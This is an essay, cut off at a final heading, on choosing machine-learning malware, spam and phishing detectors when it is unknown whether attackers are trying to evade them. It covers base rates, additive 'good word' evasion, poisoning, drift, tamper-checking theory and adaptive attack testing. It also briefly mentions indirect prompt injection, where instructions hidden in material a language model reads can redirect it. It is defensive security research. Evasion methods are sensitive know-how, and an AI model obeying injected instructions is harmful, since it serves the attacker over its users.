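# Choosing machine-learning detectors when it is unknown whether an attacker is present

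## What a detector does, with and without an attacker

A machine-learning detector is a program that reads an input, such as a file, an email or a record of network traffic, and scores how malicious it looks. Security teams use these detectors to flag malware, intrusions, phishing and misuse, often alongside older tools that match inputs against signatures, which are exact descriptions of known threats. A learned detector can also flag malicious inputs that nobody has catalogued yet. But its scores depend on statistical patterns in past examples, and someone who knows or guesses those patterns can alter a malicious input to resemble a harmless one. A detector that works well when nobody tries this may work badly when someone does, and the team choosing a detector often doesn't know whether anyone will try.

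### From file to verdict

Android apps are a clear example of the steps, and much of the research is about them. A program called a feature extractor lists an app's contents without running it. Drebin, the extractor that most researchers use, produces text strings in nine categories, including the permissions the app requests (for example, to send text messages), the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a median of 199 such strings per app across 224,965 apps from the Google Play store.

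Most detectors then compare this list with a fixed vocabulary, often 10,000 strings that the designers select from the training data. Each vocabulary string becomes a 1 if the app contains it and a 0 if not. Strings outside the vocabulary drop out, and these are the majority: the median app in that collection keeps only about 28% of its strings. In the simplest detectors every vocabulary string also has a weight, which a training procedure sets from examples that people have already labelled malicious or harmless. Strings typical of malware get positive weights and strings typical of harmless apps get negative ones. The score is then a sum,

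score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the 0 or 1 for a string and each w is its weight. The detector flags the app if the score reaches a threshold. Neural networks put further layers on top, but Herzog and colleagues show that the first layer of the common ones performs the same kind of addition, with several numbers per string in place of one.

Each weight in this procedure reflects which training examples contained a string, not what a program does, so unrepresentative examples can produce misleading weights. Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, describe a detector that their group at a US government laboratory built from short byte patterns, each of which raised or lowered a file's score. It did very well in the lab, but in its first field trial it labelled everything as malware, and the users no longer wanted it. All the harmless training files had come from a clean installation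 of Windows, so the detector had in effect learned to look for the words "Copyright Microsoft Corporation".

### What the threshold trades

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more malicious inputs but also flags more harmless ones. A detector can be set to flag everything, nothing, or something in between, and each setting has its own rates of false alarms and missed detections. The best setting depends on how the detector is used. Holt and Raff point out that home users abandon an antivirus product that keeps interrupting them, so vendors keep false alarms low, whereas investigators who already presume a machine is infected will tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing anything.

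Four measures describe the result. The detection rate (also called recall, or the true-positive rate) is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

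The false-positive rate is the easiest of these to misjudge, because malicious inputs are usually rare. Suppose a team receives 100,000 files a month, of which 1,000 are malicious and 99,000 harmless. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 malicious files and 990 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, is 49%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision only to 50%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would reduce the false alarms to 99 and increase precision to about 91%.

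This is the base-rate fallacy, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) brought to the attention of security researchers with a harsher case. Its author, Axelsson, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate near 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most learned intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates around 1 in 100. Malware detection can tolerate only slightly higher rates than intrusion detection. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) cites a ratio of 80 harmless files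 to each malicious one and says that detectors in production are usually limited to a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides most of this. On the team's 100,000 files, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give a less artificial example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They trained and tested a Drebin detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, then repeated the experiment with malware that, like the harmless apps, came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, apparently because the first detector had learned to distinguish the app markets as much as to distinguish malicious apps from harmless ones.

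F1 avoids that problem because it ignores harmless files that the detector correctly passes, but it changes with the share of files that are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.97 when 1 file in 10 is malicious, 0.93 when 1 in 100 is, and 0.64 when 1 in 1,000 is. Tests of Android detectors commonly use about 10% malware, so a team that sees a much lower share should expect a lower F1 from the same detector.

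### Good words

If a detector's score is a weighted sum and some of the weights are negative, an attacker can leave the malicious part of an input unchanged and add harmless-looking content until the score drops below the threshold.

Spammers were doing this by the early 2000s. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well it worked. They trained two weights-and-threshold filters on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, then tested how many words typical of legitimate email a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer with no access to the filter, guessing from public collections of text, needed 150 words or fewer. One who could send test messages and see which got through needed 30 or fewer. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, perhaps because so much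 spam already contained them.

Which of the two filters was better depended on whether a spammer was attacking and what the spammer could find out. On an ordinary test, one filter was clearly better, missing 31% less spam than the other at the same false-positive rate. But some of its weights were far more negative. Its most negative feature supplied 63% of the score reduction needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for the strongest such feature in the other filter. This made the more accurate filter easier to defeat for a spammer who could send test messages and who then needed as few as 9 added words, compared with 29 for the other filter. Against a spammer who could not send test messages, the more accurate filter held up slightly better, requiring 149 added words rather than 112.

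Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. After they added correctly labelled examples of the padded spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This remedy depends on the defender being able to retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek said they hoped was true.

Twenty years later, Herzog and colleagues trace the weakness of many current Android detectors to the same addition, in which harmless features cancel malicious ones. Attackers in this setting transplant fragments of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They seldom remove code, because doing so may break the malicious program, while extra unused code does no damage. Evasion that only adds content is called an additive attack.

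### Ordinary malice, evasion and drift

Evasion means altering a malicious input so that a detector passes it as harmless, without breaking what the input does. Keeping the input working limits the changes an attacker can make. The list of 0s and 1s is easy to change, but *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an arbitrary change to it may not correspond to any working program.

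A detector's clean performance is how well it does when nobody alters inputs to evade this particular detector. The stream still contains the 1,000 malicious files, and some may have been encrypted to defeat an unrelated product. Attacked performance is how well the same detector does, at the same threshold, when malicious inputs have been altered to evade it.

The chance of attack in this sense is different from how common malicious users or files are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016), for example, models a defender who meets an attacker with probability p and an innocent user otherwise, so p is the share of malicious users. A team can know the share of malicious files in its stream quite well and still not know whether the people who wrote them are working against its detector.

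Detectors also get worse when nobody is attacking them, because new data comes to differ from the training data, which is called drift. Harmless programs change as developers adopt new libraries and services, and malicious programs change too. In the Google Play collection, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period, from mid-2022 to the end of 2024, never occur in the training year of 2021, and a detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores them. McFadden and colleagues use "drift" for several kinds of change: inputs may look different, the proportion of malicious ones may shift, or the same features may come to mean something else. Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) rates abrupt drift the easiest to detect.

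In principle, drift and evasion have different causes. A new compiler alters malware whether or not any detector exists, whereas evasion is a response to detectors. In practice, the two overlap. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) repeats an older division of malware's evolution into natural (bug fixes and new functions), environmental (new compilers and libraries) and polymorphic (packing, encryption and other ways to avoid detection). *Trident* (2026) cites research which found that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, then revise them until no scanner flags them. A team that later receives the finished file sees malware that differs from last year's. The change is evasion if the developer aimed it at detectors like the team's own, and drift otherwise, but the team cannot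 tell which from the file.

Poisoning is an attack on the training data, and it changes the detector itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, places poisoning during training and evasion, in which the attacker changes only the input, after deployment. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a version of poisoning in which the attacker adds a particular pattern to harmless files and uploads them to a public platform. The defender collects the files, correctly labels them harmless and retrains the detector on them. If the attack works, the new detector treats the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and malware that carries it gets through. Protection against poisoning depends largely on controlling where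 training data come from, which is a separate problem from choosing between trained detectors.

### Two detectors

Suppose the same team, with 100,000 files a month, 1,000 of them malicious, is choosing between two detectors. Detector A catches 95% of malicious files when nobody is trying to evade it, but only 10% when attackers have altered the files to get past it. Detector B catches 80% in both cases. Both have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means 99 false alarms a month on the 99,000 harmless files. An attack doesn't change that number, because attackers alter only malicious files.

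| | Malicious files caught, none altered | Malicious files caught, all altered | False alarms, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 950 | 100 | 99 |
| Detector B | 800 | 800 | 99 |

On a conventional test, with no attacker, detector A has an F1 of 0.93 and detector B has an F1 of 0.84. A catches 150 malicious files a month that B would miss. Under attack, A's F1 drops to 0.17 while B's stays at 0.84, and B catches 700 files that A would miss. The team can deploy only one of them and must choose without knowing whether anyone is altering the files.

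## Why a team cannot know whether an attacker is present

A year without attacks on the team's detector is weak evidence that this year will also be free of them, and so a weak reason to choose detector A over B. If attackers ran a campaign against the detector in one month out of ten, at random, the team would still have a 28% chance of a year with no campaign. Even at a rate of 22% a month, about one year in twenty would be quiet. Real campaigns are probably less regular than this, since one new tool can start many of them at once, which makes past records an even less reliable guide.

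The calculation also assumes that the team would notice a campaign when it came.

### Missing alerts

When an attacker evades a detector, the detector raises no alert, so the team's records contain the failed attempts but few of the successful ones. Detector A catches 95% of ordinary malicious files and 10% of altered ones. If attackers alter 50 of the month's 1,000 malicious files, A catches about 908 instead of 950, a drop small enough to pass for normal monthly variation. If they alter all 1,000, A catches only 100. The drop would be obvious if the team knew that 1,000 malicious files had arrived, but it doesn't. It sees about 200 alerts, half of them genuine, and it would see the same if only 105 malicious files had arrived, none of them altered. Some of the missed files are discovered later, when another tool flags them or they do damage, but nobody knows what share.

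Checking a random sample of files by hand can find attacks that raised no alert, but the sample must be large. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends such audits to everyone who deploys a model, because they put a statistical ceiling on the share of inputs that are attacks. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n inputs contains no attack, the true share is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no attacks gives a ceiling of 1%, which doesn't help this team, because only 1% of its files are malicious at all. In the month when attackers altered 50 files, a larger audit of 3,000 files that A had passed would have found about three malicious ones. One or two of those would have been altered, and the analysts would have had to work out which.

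### Evasion or drift

That last step is hard even for specialists with good data. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues obtained records from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, its detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to sort. The researchers examined these by hand to find out why. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades.

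A page's contents show that it differs from the training data, but a team can only infer whether the cause is natural change or trickery. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) examines 100 phishing pages that real attackers created and that got past a security company's commercial detector. Thirteen had no logo and twelve had a different logo from the expected one. A page without a logo may come from an attacker who knows that detectors match logos, or from one who didn't bother to copy it. The paper points out that certainty would require asking the attacker.

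Changes in malware are no easier to interpret. McFadden and colleagues note that malware writers revise their programs both to avoid detection and to make them work better. A team whose detection rate falls from 95% to 85% over six months can't tell from that drop alone what caused it.

### Attackers respond to the detector

The chance of attack also depends on which detector the team deploys. Against detector A, altering a malicious file raises its chance of getting through from 5% to 90%. Against detector B, the chance is 20% whether or not the file is altered. An attacker who can find out which detector is in use therefore has a strong reason to alter files if it is A and no reason if it is B. If the team deploys B and later finds no altered files, it can't conclude that A would have been safe.

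Antivirus products differ considerably in how well they detect altered malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that most of ten leading products on VirusTotal held up well against malware altered by several automatic tools, though some were less resilient. It also reports that certain other products were highly vulnerable, and that files from most of the tools got past them fairly consistently. The same attack would therefore succeed against one company's customers and fail against another's.

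How much an attacker can learn about a detector also varies. Anyone can buy a consumer antivirus product and test files against it at home. Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, is at the other extreme. Its several layers combine learned models with other methods, and the first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with repeated queries. Because the verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, a spammer may get no usable feedback and may not even know that the system uses a learned model.

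The team also cannot easily estimate how much effort an attack would take. Researchers usually count the queries an attacker needs, assuming that fewer queries mean less effort. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, and the defender cannot know how much time an attacker is willing to spend.

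The chance of attack depends on the detector, so a team cannot use the same probability for every candidate. Game-theoretic methods of choosing a detector try to handle this.

### Could a separate test reveal altered inputs?

If a team can't tell from its records whether attackers are present, it might be able to tell by using a second program that checks each input for signs of tampering. The team could then run detector A and watch for warnings from the second program. Researchers have proposed many such programs, mostly for images, on the assumption that detecting a manipulated input is easier than classifying it correctly.

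Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are much closer in difficulty than they look. The proof compares an ordinary classifier, which must label every input (as "cat" or "malicious", for example), with a program I call a checker to avoid confusion with malware detectors. A checker also labels inputs, but it can instead reject an input that appears to have been tampered with.

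The proof also uses a measure of how far an attacker has changed an input, such as the largest change to any pixel in an image. The limit on this distance is ε. A checker is robust at distance ε for an original input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either refuses or gives the correct label. A classifier can't refuse, so it is robust at a given distance only if it labels every version within that distance correctly.

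Tramèr showed that anyone who has a checker robust at distance ε can turn it into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. The new classifier works as follows on an input that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2:

1. Run the checker. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If the checker refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of the one received until the checker accepts one, and use the label it gives to that one.

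Any label from the first step is correct, because the altered input is within ε/2 of the original and the checker never mislabels an input within ε of the original, though it may refuse to label one. The search in the second step always finds an input the checker accepts, because the original is one and is within ε/2 of the altered input. If the search finds a different input first, that input is at most ε/2 from the altered one and therefore at most ε from the original, so the checker's label for it is still correct. The distance halves because the attacker's change uses up half of the checker's range and the search uses up the other half. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

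The resulting classifier is too slow to deploy because its second step searches a vast space of possible inputs, which is intractable when the checker is a neural network. Tramèr argues that the construction is still relevant to practical checkers, because slowness doesn't seem to be what holds robust classifiers back. Image classifiers trained on altered examples can already learn to label every altered version of their training images correctly, but they still fail on new images, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power. The construction needs no data beyond what the checker used. A checker's reported results therefore deserve suspicion if they imply a classifier far better than any yet built.

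Tramèr applied this test to 14 published image checkers, comparing each one's reported robustness at its chosen distance with that of the best known classifiers at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier much more robust than any known. One of the 12, by Miller and colleagues, reportedly had 75% robust accuracy on a standard set of small photographs at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that distance. Another checker's results on handwritten digits covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker within the limit could replace a 3 with an 8.

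The checkers got these figures mainly because most had been tested only against fixed attacks, which their designers chose in advance. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the checker and designs inputs to get past it as well, is much harder to defend against. Other researchers later broke many of the 14 with adaptive attacks. As Tramèr says, the theorem alone doesn't prove any of them wrong, since one of the designers could in principle have made a breakthrough without noticing.

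A tamper test that skilled attackers can't beat would be about as hard to build as a detector that withstands those attackers. A team with such a detector would have much less need to know whether anyone was attacking.

The theorem still leaves room for useful tests. It allows a checker to cover twice the distance that a classifier can. In practice, checkers and classifiers with mathematically guaranteed robustness match this two-to-one ratio to within about two percentage points of accuracy. The theorem also does not rule out tests that recognise only known attack tools, as long as nobody mistakes them for protection against new ones. The proof concerns one input at a time, so it does not apply to signs that appear only across many inputs, such as one account submitting fifty versions of the same file.

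The theorem also requires a true distance, and some manipulations don't have one. Tramèr gives the example of stickers or patches that cover part of an image. Measuring them by their size in pixels breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two images can't be greater than the total distance of going through a third. Additive attacks on malware detectors don't fit neatly either. If a checker is robust only to added content, the search in step 2 has to remove content to get back to the original, and it may remove some of the original program along with the padding. If it does, the result is no longer the original plus additions, so the guarantee no longer applies. A tamper test for additive attacks might therefore be easier to build than the theorem suggests, though the proof doesn't show that it is.

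### How often attackers evade learned detectors

A team that can't observe its own attackers might use an estimate from elsewhere. Most academic attacks choose the most effective changes to an input by using gradients, which measure how the detector's score responds to each small change. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real incidents of this kind in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found none. They also found none among the phishing pages they studied, but they examined only pages the detector was uncertain about, so the sample excluded any page it confidently passed as harmless. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

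Later papers have mostly repeated this finding without new measurements. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) says that there are very few known cases of gradient-based attacks harming a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence in network intrusion detection. It explains that such attacks would be impractical there because outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients or easily query it, and because the features of network traffic constrain one another. The paper expects attackers to make simple changes without any knowledge of the detector.

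Simple changes are common where researchers have looked for them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports a test, on 451,000 real phishing sites, of detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. Some models that had been highly accurate on curated data did notably worse on the real sites. Attackers got past the detectors by exploiting weak points in their sequence of steps, imitating harmless logos, or just leaving logos out. This is the best field evidence that attackers evade learned detectors in ordinary use, but it covers only one kind of detector and doesn't show how many attackers adopted these tactics on purpose.

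Surveys of practitioners instead measure how many systems an attacker could reach. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of 271 people who build or run AI systems, about one in seven of them in cybersecurity. They were recruited through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box evasion attack (one with full knowledge of the model) requires. Another 34.6% allowed outsiders to submit inputs without seeing the model, which is enough for a black-box attack. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and a similar share set no limit, while only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, a range that many published attacks assume.

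The questionnaire also asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread evenly around 50, and Grosse and colleagues judged them too uninformative to use. The question format may have caused this pattern, because several unrelated questions on the same scale produced it too. The answers therefore do not establish that practitioners have no idea whether they would notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues add that the real threat may be higher than their figures suggest, because respondents could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about.

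### The case that attacks are improbable

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not pay for robust models, because the attacks are unlikely and there are cheaper ways to stop them. They reason that someone with full knowledge of a company's model has usually broken into its systems already and can do damage more directly. An intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of crafting a deceptive scan. Attackers with partial knowledge do much worse than laboratory results suggest. In one realistic test, they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. Most publicised incidents are also weak evidence that attacks are likely. Of eight prominent cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed, six were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders found and disclosed.

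Whether or not an attacker is present, training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If all errors are equally harmful and the ordinary model fails on every attack, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of inputs, that limit is 0.95 of a percentage point. A company could often reduce the risk for less money by requiring users to register, retraining the model every few months so that attacks go out of date, or adding rules that don't depend on the model.

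This is persuasive for a company that uses a model to sort invoices or forecast sales, where most inputs come from people with no wish to deceive it. However, every malicious input a security detector receives has an author who would prefer it to get through. These authors may not all be working against this particular detector, but they have the motive that Raff and colleagues find missing in most businesses.

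Two of the eight examples that Raff and colleagues give involved security detectors. In one, outsiders worked out which strings the antivirus product Cylance treated as signs of trusted software and inserted them into malware. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case, because antivirus companies have to give their product to anyone who buys it. In the other, outsiders built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter, using information that the filter left in emails, and found messages that would get past it. Raff and colleagues see no need for a robust model there, because the messages would still have to get past other parts of the company's system. They also exempt banks, governments and suppliers of models to other companies from their general advice.

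The argument that attackers have easier options is weaker for malware than for medical scans. Raff and colleagues observe that malware authors don't need machine learning to get past modern antivirus products, because they can use "packing", which compresses or encrypts a program to hide its contents. But packing is itself evasion if the aim is to get past detectors like the team's own. The evidence that attacks are rare is mostly about attacks that use gradients, whereas the team needs to know about every method that works. Raff and colleagues also didn't measure how often attacks occur. The probabilities in their risk table are their own judgements, and even there, the one threat they class as realistic is evasion by attackers with limited knowledge.

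Here too, as they acknowledge, it is a poor assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm. A fraudster who fools a loan model may move the money beyond recovery, whereas a borrower approved by mistake may pay it back. For a security detector, either could do more harm, depending on what the missed file does.

### How fast the level of attack can change

Even a good estimate of the chance of attack could go out of date within months, as events in autumn 2026 showed. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing vulnerabilities at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On November 3, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation.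 Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it dated back to September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These statements don't strictly contradict one another, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while total exploitation does not, but the agency did not announce the rise that began in September until late November.

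American agencies described much the same thing. The FBI's December 5 announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reports AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

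These reports all cover cyberattacks in general, and none of them counts attempts to evade learned detectors. The British agency said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that made them faster and more persistent at lower cost but gave them no new capability. Such persistence could still matter for detectors. The FBI lists rapid modification of failed requests among the signs of an AI-driven intrusion. An attacker who modified a blocked file in the same way would be doing what Lowd and Meek's spammers did with test messages, but without having to write each version.

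## Testing a detector in both conditions

A team that cannot tell whether attackers are present can still find out how each candidate detector would perform in either case by testing it twice, once on malicious inputs as they arrived and once on the same inputs altered to evade the detector. The results depend heavily on who alters the inputs, which inputs the team uses and how it counts successes, so the team should decide all three before testing.

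### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how much effort or money those changes take. A figure such as "80% detection under attack" means little without a threat model, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the program from scratch.

McFadden and colleagues give an example worth copying, in which an attacker tries to get Android malware past a detector while keeping the malware working and using as few changes and test submissions as possible. The attacker can change an app only by inserting code fragments taken from harmless apps. They can submit each app up to twenty times, and they learn only whether the detector flags it, not its score. They can't see the training data, but they can practise on their own detector, trained on other apps. The attack evaded the target 96.6% of the time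 when the two detectors shared a design and a set of features, compared with an average of 78.8% across all the pairings the researchers tried.

Other tests give the attacker more information, such as the score of each submission, the features that the detector reads, or the whole model. Herzog and colleagues use five attackers, each of whom can insert up to 100 fragments. The least informed knows nothing about the detector and picks fragments at random. The best informed has the full model and, at each step, picks the fragment that lowers the score most. Across the detectors in their benchmark that added content could fool, the average success rate was 62% for the random attacker and 96% for the fully informed one.

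Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) assume in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, so that its protection doesn't depend on a secret that might leak. Raff and colleagues would object that such attackers are rare. That is a reason to give results against them less weight in the final choice, but the team still needs to know those results. Testing with both a fully informed attacker and one who sees only the detector's verdicts gives the team a worst case and a more typical one.

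A test should specify the changes an attacker can make as carefully as what the attacker knows. McFadden and colleagues point out that a new attack often combines new kinds of change with a new method of choosing among them, so nobody can tell which made it succeed. They therefore gave every attack the same fragments and added an attack that chose fragments at random. The random attack evaded detectors 59.4% of the time, about as often as two published attacks (61.5% and 56.6%), so most of the published attacks' success came from the fragments.

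A test result doesn't cover attacks that the threat model excludes. Herzog and colleagues assume the attacker can only add to the malware, so their figures don't apply to malware whose author deletes or encrypts the suspicious parts.

### Altered programs that still work

The quickest way to simulate an attack is to edit the list of 0s and 1s that represents an app to the detector, flipping whichever entries lower the score most. But the edited list may not describe a working program. A feature extractor turns an app into a list, but no tool reliably turns a list back into an app, because many apps share the same list and some lists match no app. For example, if malware makes money by sending text messages and its "can send text messages" entry is changed from 1 to 0, the new list describes an app that no longer makes money.

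Changing a 0 to a 1 is easier, but to add one system call, the attacker must also add code that prepares its inputs and any libraries it needs. These can add more strings to the list. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra strings side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the score. A fragment chosen for one harmless-looking string can make an app look more malicious overall, and the researchers excluded any fragment that did.

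They set four conditions for a realistic altered program, which their own attack on Android detectors illustrates:

1. *Available transformations.* The attacker makes only changes that are possible in practice. In this attack, that meant adding code and never removing it.
2. *Preserved semantics.* The program still does what it did before, as judged by a set of tests. The researchers placed each inserted fragment behind a condition that is always false, so the fragment never runs.
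3. *Plausibility.* The program looks ordinary to a person who inspects it. The fragments came from real apps, and none could add more than one new permission or any permission that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.
4. *Robustness to preprocessing.* The changes survive any clean-up that the defender performs before running the detector. Some tools delete code that can never run, so the researchers used conditions that are hard to recognise as always false without running the program.

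An attack can meet some of these conditions and fail others. One earlier attack only added entries to the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions. The malware kept working, but a defender could undo the attack by looking for permissions that the code never used.

Tests on feature lists can still show that a detector is safe from altered programs. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working altered program can evade a detector only if some permitted change to the feature list would also evade it. If no permitted change evades the detector, no working altered program can evade it under the same threat model. If some change does, a matching program may or may not exist.

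Herzog and McFadden's groups take a middle course, running the attacks on feature lists but using fragments of real code whose effects on those lists are already known. This makes very large tests practical, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues, who built the altered apps, needed about a month to run all their experiments. However, working on the lists could count some combinations of fragments that would not work in a real app. Building the apps also leaves gaps in the results, because the tool that transplanted the fragments crashed on some apps, and the published success rates exclude them.

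### Attacks designed for the detector

A detector can do well against every published attack and still be easy to evade, because those attacks target other detectors. The test should therefore use an adaptive attacker, like those who broke many of the image checkers that Tramèr examined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is designed after the defence is complete and limited only by the threat model.

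McFadden and colleagues hardened a random forest, a detector that combines the predictions of many decision trees, by training it on malware that an older attack had altered. That attack then succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but a newer attack that learns from experience succeeded 77.4% of the time. Testing with only the older attack would have made the detector seem much more secure than it was.

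A defence that distorts the gradients many attacks follow can stop those attacks without removing the inputs that would evade the detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this as a typical reason why running existing attacks with default settings is not enough to test a defence.

Designers who try to test their defences adaptively can also miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In the newer field of indirect prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that a language model reads, many academic tests of defences still used fixed attacks, according to *Lessons from Defending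 Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A security team should therefore run the published attack tools and also give a skilled person the detector's full details and time to break it.

When a team runs several attacks, it should count an input as evading the detector if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack gets 40 of 100 previously detected files through and another gets 35 through, with 20 files in common. Reporting only the better attack gives an evasion rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both gets 55% of the files through. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends this way of counting.

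### The same threshold in both tests

The team should set each detector's threshold on clean data, at a stated false-positive rate, and use the same threshold in the attacked test. For a rate of 0.1%, for example, the team can score harmless files from after the training period and choose a threshold that only 1 in 1,000 of them reaches. Lowering the threshold for the attacked test alone would be unrealistic, because in deployment the team wouldn't know when to lower it.

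The detection rates of two detectors are comparable only if their false-positive rates are similar. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) raised a Drebin detector's average detection rate over two years from 49% to 91% just by increasing the share of malicious apps in its training data from 10% to 95%. This also raised the number of false alarms over those two years from 596 to 13,978.

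Measures that average over all possible thresholds, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), can hide a large loss at the threshold in use. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an ordinary Drebin detector and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, which spreads weight more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They tuned the hardened version to lose at most 2% in AUC. But at a threshold of zero, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps (90%), while the hardened one caught only 4,108 (69%). The two detectors may have had different false-positive rates at that threshold, so hardening may account for only part of the gap.

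Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes many harmless files. If a detector flags 10 of 10,000 harmless files, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. If it flags 99 of 99,000, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. Harmless files also change over time, so the false-positive rate during the test may differ from the one the team chose, and the team should report it too.

### Later data in realistic proportions

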